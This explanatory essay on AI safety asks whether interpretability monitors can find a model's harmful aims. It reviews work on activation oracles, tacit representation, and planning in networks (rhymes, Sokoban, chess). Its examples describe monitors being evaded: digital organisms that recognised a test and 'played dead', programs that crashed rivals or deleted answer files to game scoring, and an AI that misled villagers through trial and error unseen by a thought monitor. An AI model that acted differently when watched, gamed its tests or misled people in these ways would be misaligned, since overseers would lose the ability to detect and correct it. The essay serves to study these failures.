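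These failures are all hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any case in which it fails, because they want one that still works for systems far more capable than people. A method that fails their standard might work well on most real networks.

### When a translation exists

More recent theory asks when an AI's concepts must be translatable at all. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are the taps in two village houses. A person explains why they run dry together with the variable "the well is empty", while an AI uses some other variable that also accounts fully for the connection. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the AI's variable is guaranteed to determine the person's if, and only if,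 the person's meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows whether the well is empty, one tap gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either tap alone is enough to tell whether the well is empty.

Redundancy is necessary because the AI's variable might be just the state of one tap. That state would account for the connection between the taps, so the person's variable must be recoverable from that tap alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee also holds only approximately.

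"The well is empty" is therefore a good candidate for translation. "The household was harmed" is a worse one, because harm depends on whether the household would otherwise have had water, which no tap reveals. The theorem also requires the AI to predict the taps, which the AI in variant B doesn't do. It proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

An inspector might also find the wrong translation. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a translation between two sets of concepts is perfectly consistent but swaps the meanings of "one" and "zero". A similar mistake could lead her to read "empty" as "full". The paper describes using a probe to match the concepts correctly, so she would need some wells whose level she already knew.

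### Asking a model about another model's activations

Researchers have begun to train language models to translate other models' activations into plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about the activations they are given. In one demonstration, an oracle was given activations from a model trained to get users to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and it revealed both the model's goal and the secret word. This is encouraging, but people and language models share the concept of a tree, so the demonstration doesn't test the case that worried Christiano and colleagues most, in which an AI's concepts don't match human ones.

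Oracles also have more ordinary faults. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in the activations from information an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. So a model may be representing a well even if the oracle doesn't mention one.

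*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to get honest answers from the model itself. During training, developers condition the model on evaluators of varying quality. In use, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, in the hope of drawing on knowledge that no real evaluator could check. The risk is that the model will answer as it would for an unusually careful person instead of for someone who knows the truth, in which case it would still be a human simulator, though a better one.

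### Consequences the planner never worked out

Even a perfect translator can report only what the AI has worked out. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem accordingly, counting a wrong answer as a failure only if the model knows better. If the inspector asked whether anyone in the village will go without water, the AI in variant B could honestly reply that it has no information about a village. If she asked for all its predictions instead, she would learn that W7 will be empty. She would still need a map to learn that W7 is the village well and a census to learn that 100 households depend on it.

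In variant A, the AI makes no prediction about the well, so the inspector would have to take the pumping schedule and model the river below the factory herself. An engineer could do this with ordinary tools, and access to the AI's activations would not help. This approach is less useful when people can't work out what a plan does. Suppose the AI designs a new coolant that is too complicated for any chemist to analyse, and the AI's predictions stop at the factory's outflow pipe. The inspector could read everything the AI knows about the coolant and still not learn what it will do to the people who drink from the river, because nobody, including the AI, has worked that out.

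## Where a harmful plan gets selected

If nobody has worked out what a new coolant does to people, any harm it causes is an accident. Other harm fits a plan too well to be an accident. Suppose a village's wells run dry every summer, in wet years as well as dry ones, and run dry again soon after the villagers dig deeper. Chance doesn't explain this. A set of pumps can be run in many ways, and something must be selecting certain ways because they empty the wells.

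Selection is the process that picks one plan from many because of its results. It is hard to dispute that a well-fitted plan needs selection. In the earlier example of 20 steps with five options at each, only 1,000 of about 95 trillion possible sequences worked, so a planner that succeeds nine times in ten isn't choosing at random. But this leaves open where the selection happened. An inspector who reads a model's activations is looking in one place, and there are at least four:

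- The model may search through possible plans while it works.
- Training may have given the model habits that serve the outcome.
- The model may try things in the world and keep whatever succeeds.
- Another model, or a person, may have chosen the plan and handed out the pieces.

None of this applies to variant A of the river example, where the AI modeled the river only as far as the factory. The AI selected its schedule to keep costs low. Neither the AI nor anything else selected the schedule because it would dry up wells, so there is no harmful aim to find.

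### Search inside the model

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with a tree search. The search explores possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. The network scores the resulting positions, and the program selects moves based on how well their continuations score on average. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this example in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* to argue that the reasons for a decision may not be written down anywhere.

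A tiny search with invented scores shows how that can happen:

| Move | Scores of the positions it may lead to | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 |

The program plays A, although B could lead to the best single position. None of the eight positions contains the reason for this choice. In a very deep search, the reason is spread over a huge number of positions, and Smith concludes that only the system as a whole represents it. Smith concedes in a footnote that some variable presumably stands for the decision to play A. But an inspector who read that variable would learn only what the program is about to do, which she could learn by watching it.

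The example is less of a threat to monitoring than it may appear, because an inspector could find AlphaZero's aim even though its reasons are scattered. The program can't compare two moves without scores that estimate how well the game will go. An inspector who found the part of the network that produces those scores would learn what the search optimizes for. Likewise, she might never learn why one pumping schedule beat another, but she could learn that the AI compares schedules by cost.

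She would still have to interpret the score, because it is only a number, and if the network learned for itself which outcomes to score highly, no label explains its scores. She could change the predicted outcomes one at a time and see which changes affect the score. If the score rose whenever the predicted level at W7 fell, she would have found an aim to lower that level, even though the AI represented the well in neutral terms.

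The search may also happen partly outside the network. In AlphaZero, ordinary program code runs the search and calls the network repeatedly to score positions. The network's features concern the position being scored at that moment, and the code compares the moves. Someone who read only the features would see how positions were evaluated but would miss the selection of a move. Language models may not contain anything like this. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and offers AlphaZero only as a clear proof that tacit reasons are possible.

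Search can produce long plans that have no precedent in training. With five options at each step, there are 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps, too many for a program to score. But it can score unfinished plans, keep the ten best after each step, and extend only those. It then scores 930 plans in total: 5 at step 1, 25 at step 2, and 50 at each of the other 18 steps. This shortcut works only if the score of an unfinished plan is a reasonable guide to where the plan leads. If the scores were guesses until step 20, the program would reach that step with ten random sequences, and almost certainly none of them would work. A program that plans far ahead by scoring so few plans must therefore carry information about the outcome from early on, which gives an inspector many chances to find it. This makes the case for monitoring stronger here than in the other three places.

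### The queen that came out early

Training can select a behaviour without producing a system that searches for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a chess programmer say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the program explicitly represented the idea that it should get its queen out early.

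*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes the passage and considers how such a program might work. The program might have a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen. While playing, it would then form the goal of moving its queen. Cummins finds this version boring, but an inspector could find the goal by watching the program run, even though nobody had written it into the code.

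In other versions, the program never forms the goal:

- It considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to more valuable ones if it finds no acceptable move. Its standard for an acceptable move rewards aggression, which suits the later stages of a game. Few opening moves are aggressive enough, so the program gets to its queen too soon.
- It has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them in similar ways, until it can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins says that the goal is then the opponent's.
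- It contains the instruction to bring out the queen early, but merely executes it. It can't use the instruction as a premise or test it against evidence. A rubber band likewise stretches when someone pulls it, without representing any rule about stretching.

In all three cases, an inspector who looked only at what the running program represents would miss its tendency to move the queen early. In the program that evaluates its pieces in order, she would find a ranking of pieces and a measure of aggression, which both look innocent. In the program with poor tactics, she would find nothing that explains the early queen moves and would have to study its games. If the program just executes an instruction, she would have to read the code. The nearest equivalent to code in a neural network is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how one layer's activations produce the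 next layer's.

But moving the queen out early was a weakness, and apparently nobody had selected it. The example shows that a system can have a reliable tendency without representing it, but not that such tendencies can add up to the pursuit of a distant outcome. To show that, suppose that early queen moves won games, and that training kept the versions of the program that won most often. The trained program would then bring out its queen early because doing so had won games during training, even though it represented neither the tendency nor its connection with winning.

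### Tacit representation

In *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, Spitzer (2016) takes the distinction between explicit and tacit representation from Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. Dennett also recognises a third kind, implicit representation, which covers whatever follows logically from a system's explicit representations. If a system stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 without looking up a rule of arithmetic, because its engineers designed the circuits to produce the right answer. Someone inspecting the circuits at work would find the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but no rules.

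Cummins refuses to say that the chess program believes it should move its queen, while Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations that carry information and have the function of carrying it. The dispute makes little difference to an inspector, who can't put a tacit representation on a list of features on either view.

Spitzer also discusses an example that, unlike arithmetic, involves a goal. A female cricket reliably finds a mate by following his song. The philosopher Andy Clark, drawing on research by Barbara Webb, describes a simple mechanism for this. The cricket's tracheal tube transmits sound especially well at her species' frequency. Each burst of song makes her turn and walk towards it, and because the song repeats, she can correct her course as she goes. She doesn't need separate abilities to recognise the song, locate its source and plan a route. She needs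 no map, and on Clark's account nothing in her deserves to be called an internal representation.

A tacit aim can be fairly flexible. A female cricket can reach a singing male from different starting points and recover from a wrong turn. But the mechanism works only because males sing at a certain frequency and in repeated bursts, so she would presumably walk just as readily to a loudspeaker playing the same sound.

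Smith's larger example is that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, which is roughly how well they and their relatives pass on their genes. They do this through many separate behaviours and, like bacteria, don't need to represent the goal. Tacit selection can evidently produce very complicated behaviour, but natural selection had billions of years to do it.

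A complicated set of habits is different, though, from a plan for a new situation. In Cummins's example, an expert repairer whose appliance won't start simply checks the plug, while a novice remembers that an unplugged appliance won't start and works out that she should check the plug. The expert is faster, and Cummins expects the two methods to produce different kinds of mistakes.

In the river example, suppose that developers accidentally rewarded an AI for emptying W7 in thousands of simulated summers. The AI might learn to pump hard after rain and at night without representing an empty well internally. If the villagers then dug a deeper well, which had never happened in training, the AI would keep the same habits, and the new well might keep its water. An AI that represented the empty well and tracked the actual water level could notice that it was failing and change the schedule. Developers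 could use this difference as a test. The more successfully an AI pursues an outcome in situations unlike its training, the harder it is to believe that its aim is purely tacit.

Training can also produce a model that searches, or one that recombines general skills as the AI in Soares's laboratory story did. Selection then happens inside the model as well, and the outcome it searches for may be explicit in the model even though nobody specified it.

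### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Tacit knowledge is a problem for enumerative safety because a list of features includes only explicit content. In the same essay, Smith considers it well supported that networks represent some or many features as directions in their activations (the weak hypothesis), but probably false that they represent all or almost all features that way (the strong hypothesis).

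Enumerative safety depends on the strong hypothesis and on what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without knowing the rest of the computation. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of features describes the whole model.

Smith doubts the monosemanticity assumption for several reasons. A program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions. A network might have a direction for such a count, but the count wouldn't correspond to anything in the network's input or output text. Researchers who label directions by looking at the texts that activate them would struggle to understand this one. Such labels can also mislead. In small language models, Smith found directions that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated many of these directions suggested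 a more specific role.

A further argument against the strong hypothesis comes from Dennett. Saying that a chess player pictures the board doesn't explain how the player chooses a move, because the player still has to choose one on the imagined board, which is almost the same problem. A network could likewise look up an explicit rule for how knights move, but some part of it must then apply the rule. If applying a rule always required another rule, the explanation would never end, so at some point the network has to act without looking anything up.

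The regress proves that some of what a network knows is tacit. It doesn't prove that the network's aims are tacit, because the tacit part might be limited to simple skills such as applying a rule or comparing two numbers. Smith accepts that networks represent many interesting things explicitly and that current methods can find them. The essay concludes that an inspector who finds a dangerous aim among a model's features has learned something important, but that the model may still have such an aim if she finds none.

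Even an explicit feature might escape the usual tools. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that a layer stores features as directions from the claim that someone can read them with a linear decoder, which is a weighted sum of the activations. They cite older results that apply when only *k* of *m* possible features are active at once. A layer then needs a number of neurons on the order of

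k · log(m/k)

provided that the decoder may be non-linear. With a million possible features and 50 active at once, this is 50 × ln(20,000), or about 495, times some constant. A linear probe is a simpler decoder, so those results don't guarantee that it can recover a feature that the layer stores.

### Ofria's organisms

In simulated evolution, selection has produced something that looks very much like deception in systems too simple to think about deceiving anyone. These simulations copy small programs with random changes, and some versions leave more copies than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from the field, including one involving the computer scientist Charles Ofria.

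Ofria was studying how simulated organisms cope with frequent mutations. The organisms could perform tasks that made their code run faster, so that they replicated faster. He wanted to separate this advantage from their ability to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to eliminate every mutation that raised the replication rate. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

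Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, as if playing dead in front of a predator.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and survivors could then use the task to replicate faster. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

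Someone inspecting the organisms that played dead would have found code that responded to certain inputs by stopping, with no reference to Ofria or to a test. She might still have wondered what the response was for. She would have learned even less from the later organisms, which didn't distinguish the test from normal life. She would have found only a random choice about whether to perform a task. The choice was there because the system had deleted organisms that performed the task every time, but she couldn't have learned that from a single organism without knowing the population's history.

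A test like Ofria's can fail even if it catches nearly everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one organism in a population of a million gets past it, and that its descendants multiply 10% faster per generation than the others. If nothing else interferes, they will be as numerous as the others after about 145 generations, since 1.1¹⁴⁵ is roughly a million. Gradient descent in AI training also reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, regardless of how it came about, though the comparison is loose because gradient descent doesn't breed a population.

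Other cases that Lehman and colleagues describe resemble sabotage. In a university class in 1997, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved neural network won many games by immediately requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their records of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed. The network's only input was the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. In another project, an evolved program deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and its rivals.

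All of these are single tricks. Evolution has no foresight, so a more elaborate adaptation usually needs stages that are each useful. According to a leading theory, feathers kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly. Similarly, training could fit a model to a long, harmful plan without giving it an explicit aim, but probably only if parts of the plan had raised the model's score and similar situations had occurred many times in training. Developers could then look for the aim in the training record. If the score rose whenever a simulated well ran dry, they could find this by examining the score, even if no feature in the finished network represented a dry well.

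### Trial and error in the world

Selection can continue after training. An alignment researcher who wrote about Ofria's organisms in 2023 argued that an AI can arrive at a harmful plan through its interaction with the world, although people expect this to happen in its thoughts. Suppose developers have trained an AI never to think about how to deceive anyone, but it still does better at its tasks when people have certain false beliefs. Misleading people takes work and rarely succeeds by chance, but over a long deployment the AI can try one approach after another until something succeeds. No step in this search has to be a deceptive thought, so a monitor for deceptive thoughts would find nothing, and an overseer would have to judge the consequences of what the AI does.

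Suppose the factory's AI has to send the village's 100 households a monthly notice about the factory's water use, and complaints count against the AI. It tries four versions in four months and receives 12, 9, 3 and 8 complaints. From then on, it uses the third, which happens to put the amount of water on the last page, where few people read it. The villagers now underestimate how much water the factory takes, although the AI has never considered what they believe.

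The researcher is right that an inspector searching this AI's thoughts couldn't find a plan to mislead anyone, because the AI doesn't know why the third wording works. But the AI does have to represent the number of complaints and prefer fewer of them, and an inspector could find both. The inspector would have to realise for herself that people might complain less because they know less.

Trial and error also requires a record of what happened. A model with fixed weights and no notes can't learn in May from complaints it received in April. The record might be in the text the model is working on, in its notes or in a database. An inspector who read only the activations from a single run might miss it, but such records are often much easier to read than activations. An overseer may therefore still be able to observe the selection, even though it happens outside the model's individual thoughts.

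This process can find longer plans when the AI gets feedback after each step. Suppose a plan has five steps with five options at each, and only one sequence works. If the AI learns nothing until it has tried a complete sequence, it needs about 1,560 attempts on average and 3,125 at worst. With 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences. But if the AI can see after each step whether that step was right, it needs an average of three tries per step, or about 60 for all 20.

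Each failed attempt also gives people a chance to notice. If each failure independently has a 1% chance of alerting someone, the AI with feedback at every step has about a 67% chance of completing all 20 steps unnoticed. The AI with the five-step plan and no feedback along the way has about a 3% chance. Trial and error is therefore best at finding short tricks, or longer plans in which each stage brings some visible benefit. It can't find a plan that has to work the first time, unless the AI can practise elsewhere.

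Ofria's last proposal was to watch for the harmful result and stop the AI when it begins. The researcher didn't find this reassuring, because people might notice a dangerous result only when it was too late to prevent. Overseers also seemed unable to judge every action of an AI more intelligent than themselves by its long-term effects. The proposed alternative was to give the AI goals that include not deceiving people, so that it would use its own understanding of consequences to notice when it was misleading someone.

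The researcher argued that the AI must be capable of this understanding because the whole system had deceived people. But that system includes the world that supplied the feedback, so the AI itself may lack the understanding. The AI with the four notices found a misleading wording by counting complaints, and might be unable to explain why it misled people. A sincere wish to be honest would help only if the AI also investigated why its methods worked.

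To give an AI such goals, the researcher hoped to work out the general structure of objectives in systems of this kind, then search a model for that structure directly. This could be easier than listing every feature, and it suits a model that compares plans by an internal score. It would be much less useful for a model with a tacit aim, which might contain no separate structure for the objective.

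### Another model, or a person

The aim can also belong to someone other than the model doing the work, as when good opponents drew out the chess program's queen. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse a combination of individually safe models, and they recommended that developers not test models only in isolation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, whose operators had presented tasks to Anthropic's model Claude as innocent.

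In cases like these, the people directing the models have the harmful aim. If a model receives the same inputs from them as from an honest client and does the task in exactly the same way, its activations are also the same. An inspector then can't find the aim in the model's features, just as she couldn't tell the village from the empty valley from identical activations. If the model guesses what the task is for, it might represent a suspicion of harm, a feature that a monitor could detect, although the aim still isn't the model's own.

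If another AI divides up the work, an inspector with access to that AI can look for the aim there. Soares's example of an AI that writes a second AI to do a task for it is a reason to inspect both. Several AIs might also arrive at a harmful arrangement that none of them aims at. One could control the pumping, another write the notices and a third schedule inspections of the wells, each adjusting to what the others did last month. If their combined behaviour kept the village from objecting, the arrangement would have been selected through trial and error among them, and someone who read only one of the AIs would see only part of that process.

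When a person holds the aim, the plan can be as complex as that person can make it. The limits of any single model matter less, because the person can decide what each piece is for and change the plan when something goes wrong. The organisation that runs the models can't observe the person's aim directly, but it may have records of many requests, which together could show a pattern that no single request does.

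How much planning the person leaves to the model affects what an inspector can find. Suppose the factory's owner secretly wants the villagers to leave. If he decides how much water to take each day and asks an AI only to pump that much, the AI needs only the daily amounts. If he asks it to keep W7 empty in any weather, it has to predict the level at W7 or learn some other way to control it, and it will probably represent that level explicitly if it has to handle new situations. It still doesn't need to represent the fact that W7 is a well, or his reason for wanting it empty.

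## What experiments show about planning inside networks

An AI that has to keep a well empty in any weather will probably represent the water level, but so far this is only an argument. Researchers have tested similar predictions on smaller tasks. They take a network that reliably reaches some outcome several steps ahead, look for activity that represents the outcome, change that activity, and check whether the network's behavior changes.

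The intervention matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Barez and colleagues describe years of work cataloguing the information in networks' activations, and they warn researchers to think carefully about what follows from it. A probe may be able to read a future outcome from the activations, but that information is an outcome representation only if it also influences what the network does.

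### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. In their main example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it writes one word at a time, doesn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

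The researchers found these features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It replaces part of the model's computation with 30 million features and lets researchers trace how one feature affects another. The replacement is imperfect, so they checked their findings by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the earlier words in the line, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model could end the line with "green". In the carrot couplet, this worked only at the line break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word whose feature they had activated 70% of the time.

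This is very close to what defenders of monitoring expect. The network's activity represents something that hasn't happened yet, and changing that activity changes both the ending and the steps leading to it.

However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Perhaps their dictionary had no features for the planned words in the other poems, or perhaps the model doesn't always plan. They couldn't tell which, and a safety inspector who found no plan would have the same problem. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are cases where it worked.

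### Other models, and a plan that nothing uses

The carrot couplet comes from one closed model, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 23 models that anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights). They used a much simpler method than a transcoder. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token. For most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

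Maar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the words in the middle of a line to suit its ending. They took lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the final word and the couplet's first line, and had each model supply the missing word. Even without a sign that the text was from a poem, every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that this sort of planning is universal and begins at about 1 billion parameters.

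Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion by separating the information a model contains from the information it uses. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. First, they trained linear probes on the activations at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency alone. In couplets, the probes did far better, especially in the largest models. In Gemma-3, the advantage of a probe at the line break over one at the next token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

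The researchers then tested the same activations by patching. Suppose one first line ends in "fright" and another in "rain". If they copy the activations at the line break from the "rain" run into the "fright" run, a model that relies on a plan stored there should rhyme with "rain". Gemma-3-27B did so in up to 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, although the probes had detected the rhyme there. Patching at the last word of the first line did work in those two models.

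These results are compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, who intervened at either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. A model that looks back at "fright" can still choose words that lead up to a rhyme. But it is looking back at a sound already in the text, which limits how the next line can end without representing any particular ending. Whether this counts as representing the outcome depends partly on how "representing" is defined. An inspector who examined Qwen3-32B at the line break would have found something that looked like a plan but had almost no influence on the poem.

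Experiments on Gemma-3-27B also show that testing components one at a time can miss a plan that affects the output. Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching the heads one at a time had no measurable effect, and patching the two or three most likely heads together did almost nothing. But when they patched five heads together, the model switched to the other rhyme in 46% of attempts, nearly three-quarters of the effect of replacing all the activations.

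### A plan for pushing boxes

Sokoban gives a network more of an environment to act on than a poem does. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. Unlike the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this one was model-free, meaning its designers had given it no component for predicting the effects of its actions.

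The agent had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that it might plan square by square, and trained probes for two things:

- whether the agent would step onto a given square later in the game, and from which direction;
- whether it would push a box off that square, and in which direction.

Each probe assigned a square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. It used only the 32 numbers for that square, and with just 160 weights (32 × 5) it could do little of the computation itself. The probes did much better than similar ones given only the board. When their outputs were drawn as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

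The agent also seemed to evaluate these routes. In some levels, it began with an obvious route, found that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. It extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of internal computation, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

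To test causation, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the direction for "never" to squares along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added a direction that pointed towards it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with directions from untrained, random probes.

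| Layer | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions gave very uneven results, but the trained directions did better on average in every layer. This is the best evidence so far that a capable planner represents what it aims at. The agent's activity represented future positions of the boxes, the agent revised it when a route failed, and the researchers could use it to choose the agent's route.

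The Sokoban result is less encouraging for a monitor that looks for harm concepts. Each arrow represents only a box moving from one square to another. The arrows would be the same if one of the targets were in front of a fire exit. Bush and colleagues could read the plan because they knew the rules of Sokoban and guessed correctly how the agent would divide up the board. The board also marks the targets, so they didn't have to discover the agent's goal. They found signs of planning in a second game and in an agent with a different architecture, but say that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

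### Chess moves that the network sees and doesn't play

An earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024), found something similar in chess. It tested the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play, which are hard to solve without thinking ahead. Patching the activations for a single square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move if a piece would land on that square later in the line. This look-ahead takes place inside the network, unlike AlphaZero's search.

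Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. They also thought chess might favour look-ahead unusually strongly. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network and found that it could process information about the board up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considered several lines. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

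Another follow-up suggests that it may be hard to predict a network's behaviour by reading its plans. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network has in a sense forgotten, where the correct move is left with only a residual probability. It concludes that look-ahead still works on these puzzles, but learned priors override it. A prior here is roughly a habit of preferring moves that are usually good.

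An inspector who finds a plan in a network like this can't assume that the network will follow it. The network may not carry out a harmful plan, and even if the plan is harmless, the network may act on a habit instead. Training can select a habit because of the outcome it leads to, without the habit representing that outcome.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which, unlike a probe, doesn't require researchers to choose a concept first. It lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations of one layer affects the final layer, and averaged this over many tokens in a thousand texts. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer, and the reading for activations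 *h* is

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J·h) )

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to find words the model could output in many contexts, even if it never outputs them in this one.

The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. Each word has a direction in the activations, so the researchers could swap the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing anything else. The model then answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus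 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They also repeated the rhyme experiment. After a first line about a soldier who marches "into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". As in the carrot couplet, the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, here from "coming" to "morning", although the model and method were different.

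These word directions make up only a small part of the activations. For an unspoken intermediate concept such as "China", they accounted for about 10–15% of the variation in the direction that a probe found. Swapping that small part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping all the rest changed it in only 28%. When the researchers also held the word directions at their original values, so that the rest couldn't act through them, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6% of trials. For this kind of reasoning, most of a model's representation of a concept has little effect on the answer, and the part that does affect it is readable.

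### What goes on without them

Much else doesn't depend on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages of Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read various questions:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Say hello in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
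| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but the model used it only for the first three. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same width, so it had to keep track of how many characters it had written. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

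The line breaks are an important case for the critics of enumerative safety. The model reliably produced a certain result, so it must have had the information it needed, but it couldn't express the representation it used in words. An inspector who relied on the lens would have found no sign of that representation. A probe for character counts might have worked better, but the inspector would have had to think of training one.

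In some or most of the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this in the widest band of layers, the model's score on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It could still classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but its summaries, translations and sonnets got much worse.

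They suggest that flexible thinking uses representations a model can put into words, while automatic processing doesn't need them. If so, a new plan for a new situation should be easier to read than a practised one. But they admit that it isn't always obvious which tasks are automatic, and suggest counting a task as automatic if the model can still do it after these representations are removed. An inspector therefore can't assume in advance that a particular kind of harmful behaviour will be readable. They note that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might not be.

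The lens has other blind spots. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to express may be missing. It also works unevenly. In one experiment, they exchanged countries, months, animals or number words in questions such as "what is the capital of France?" The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries gave the best results and number words some of the worst. Perhaps the model handles small numbers in some other way, or perhaps it represents them in directions that don't match the words. Either would be a problem in variant B of the river example, where the only trace of the village's dry well is a number. (In a sum, though, the lens did show the intermediate results 21 and 42 in the right order.)

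### A deliberately hidden objective

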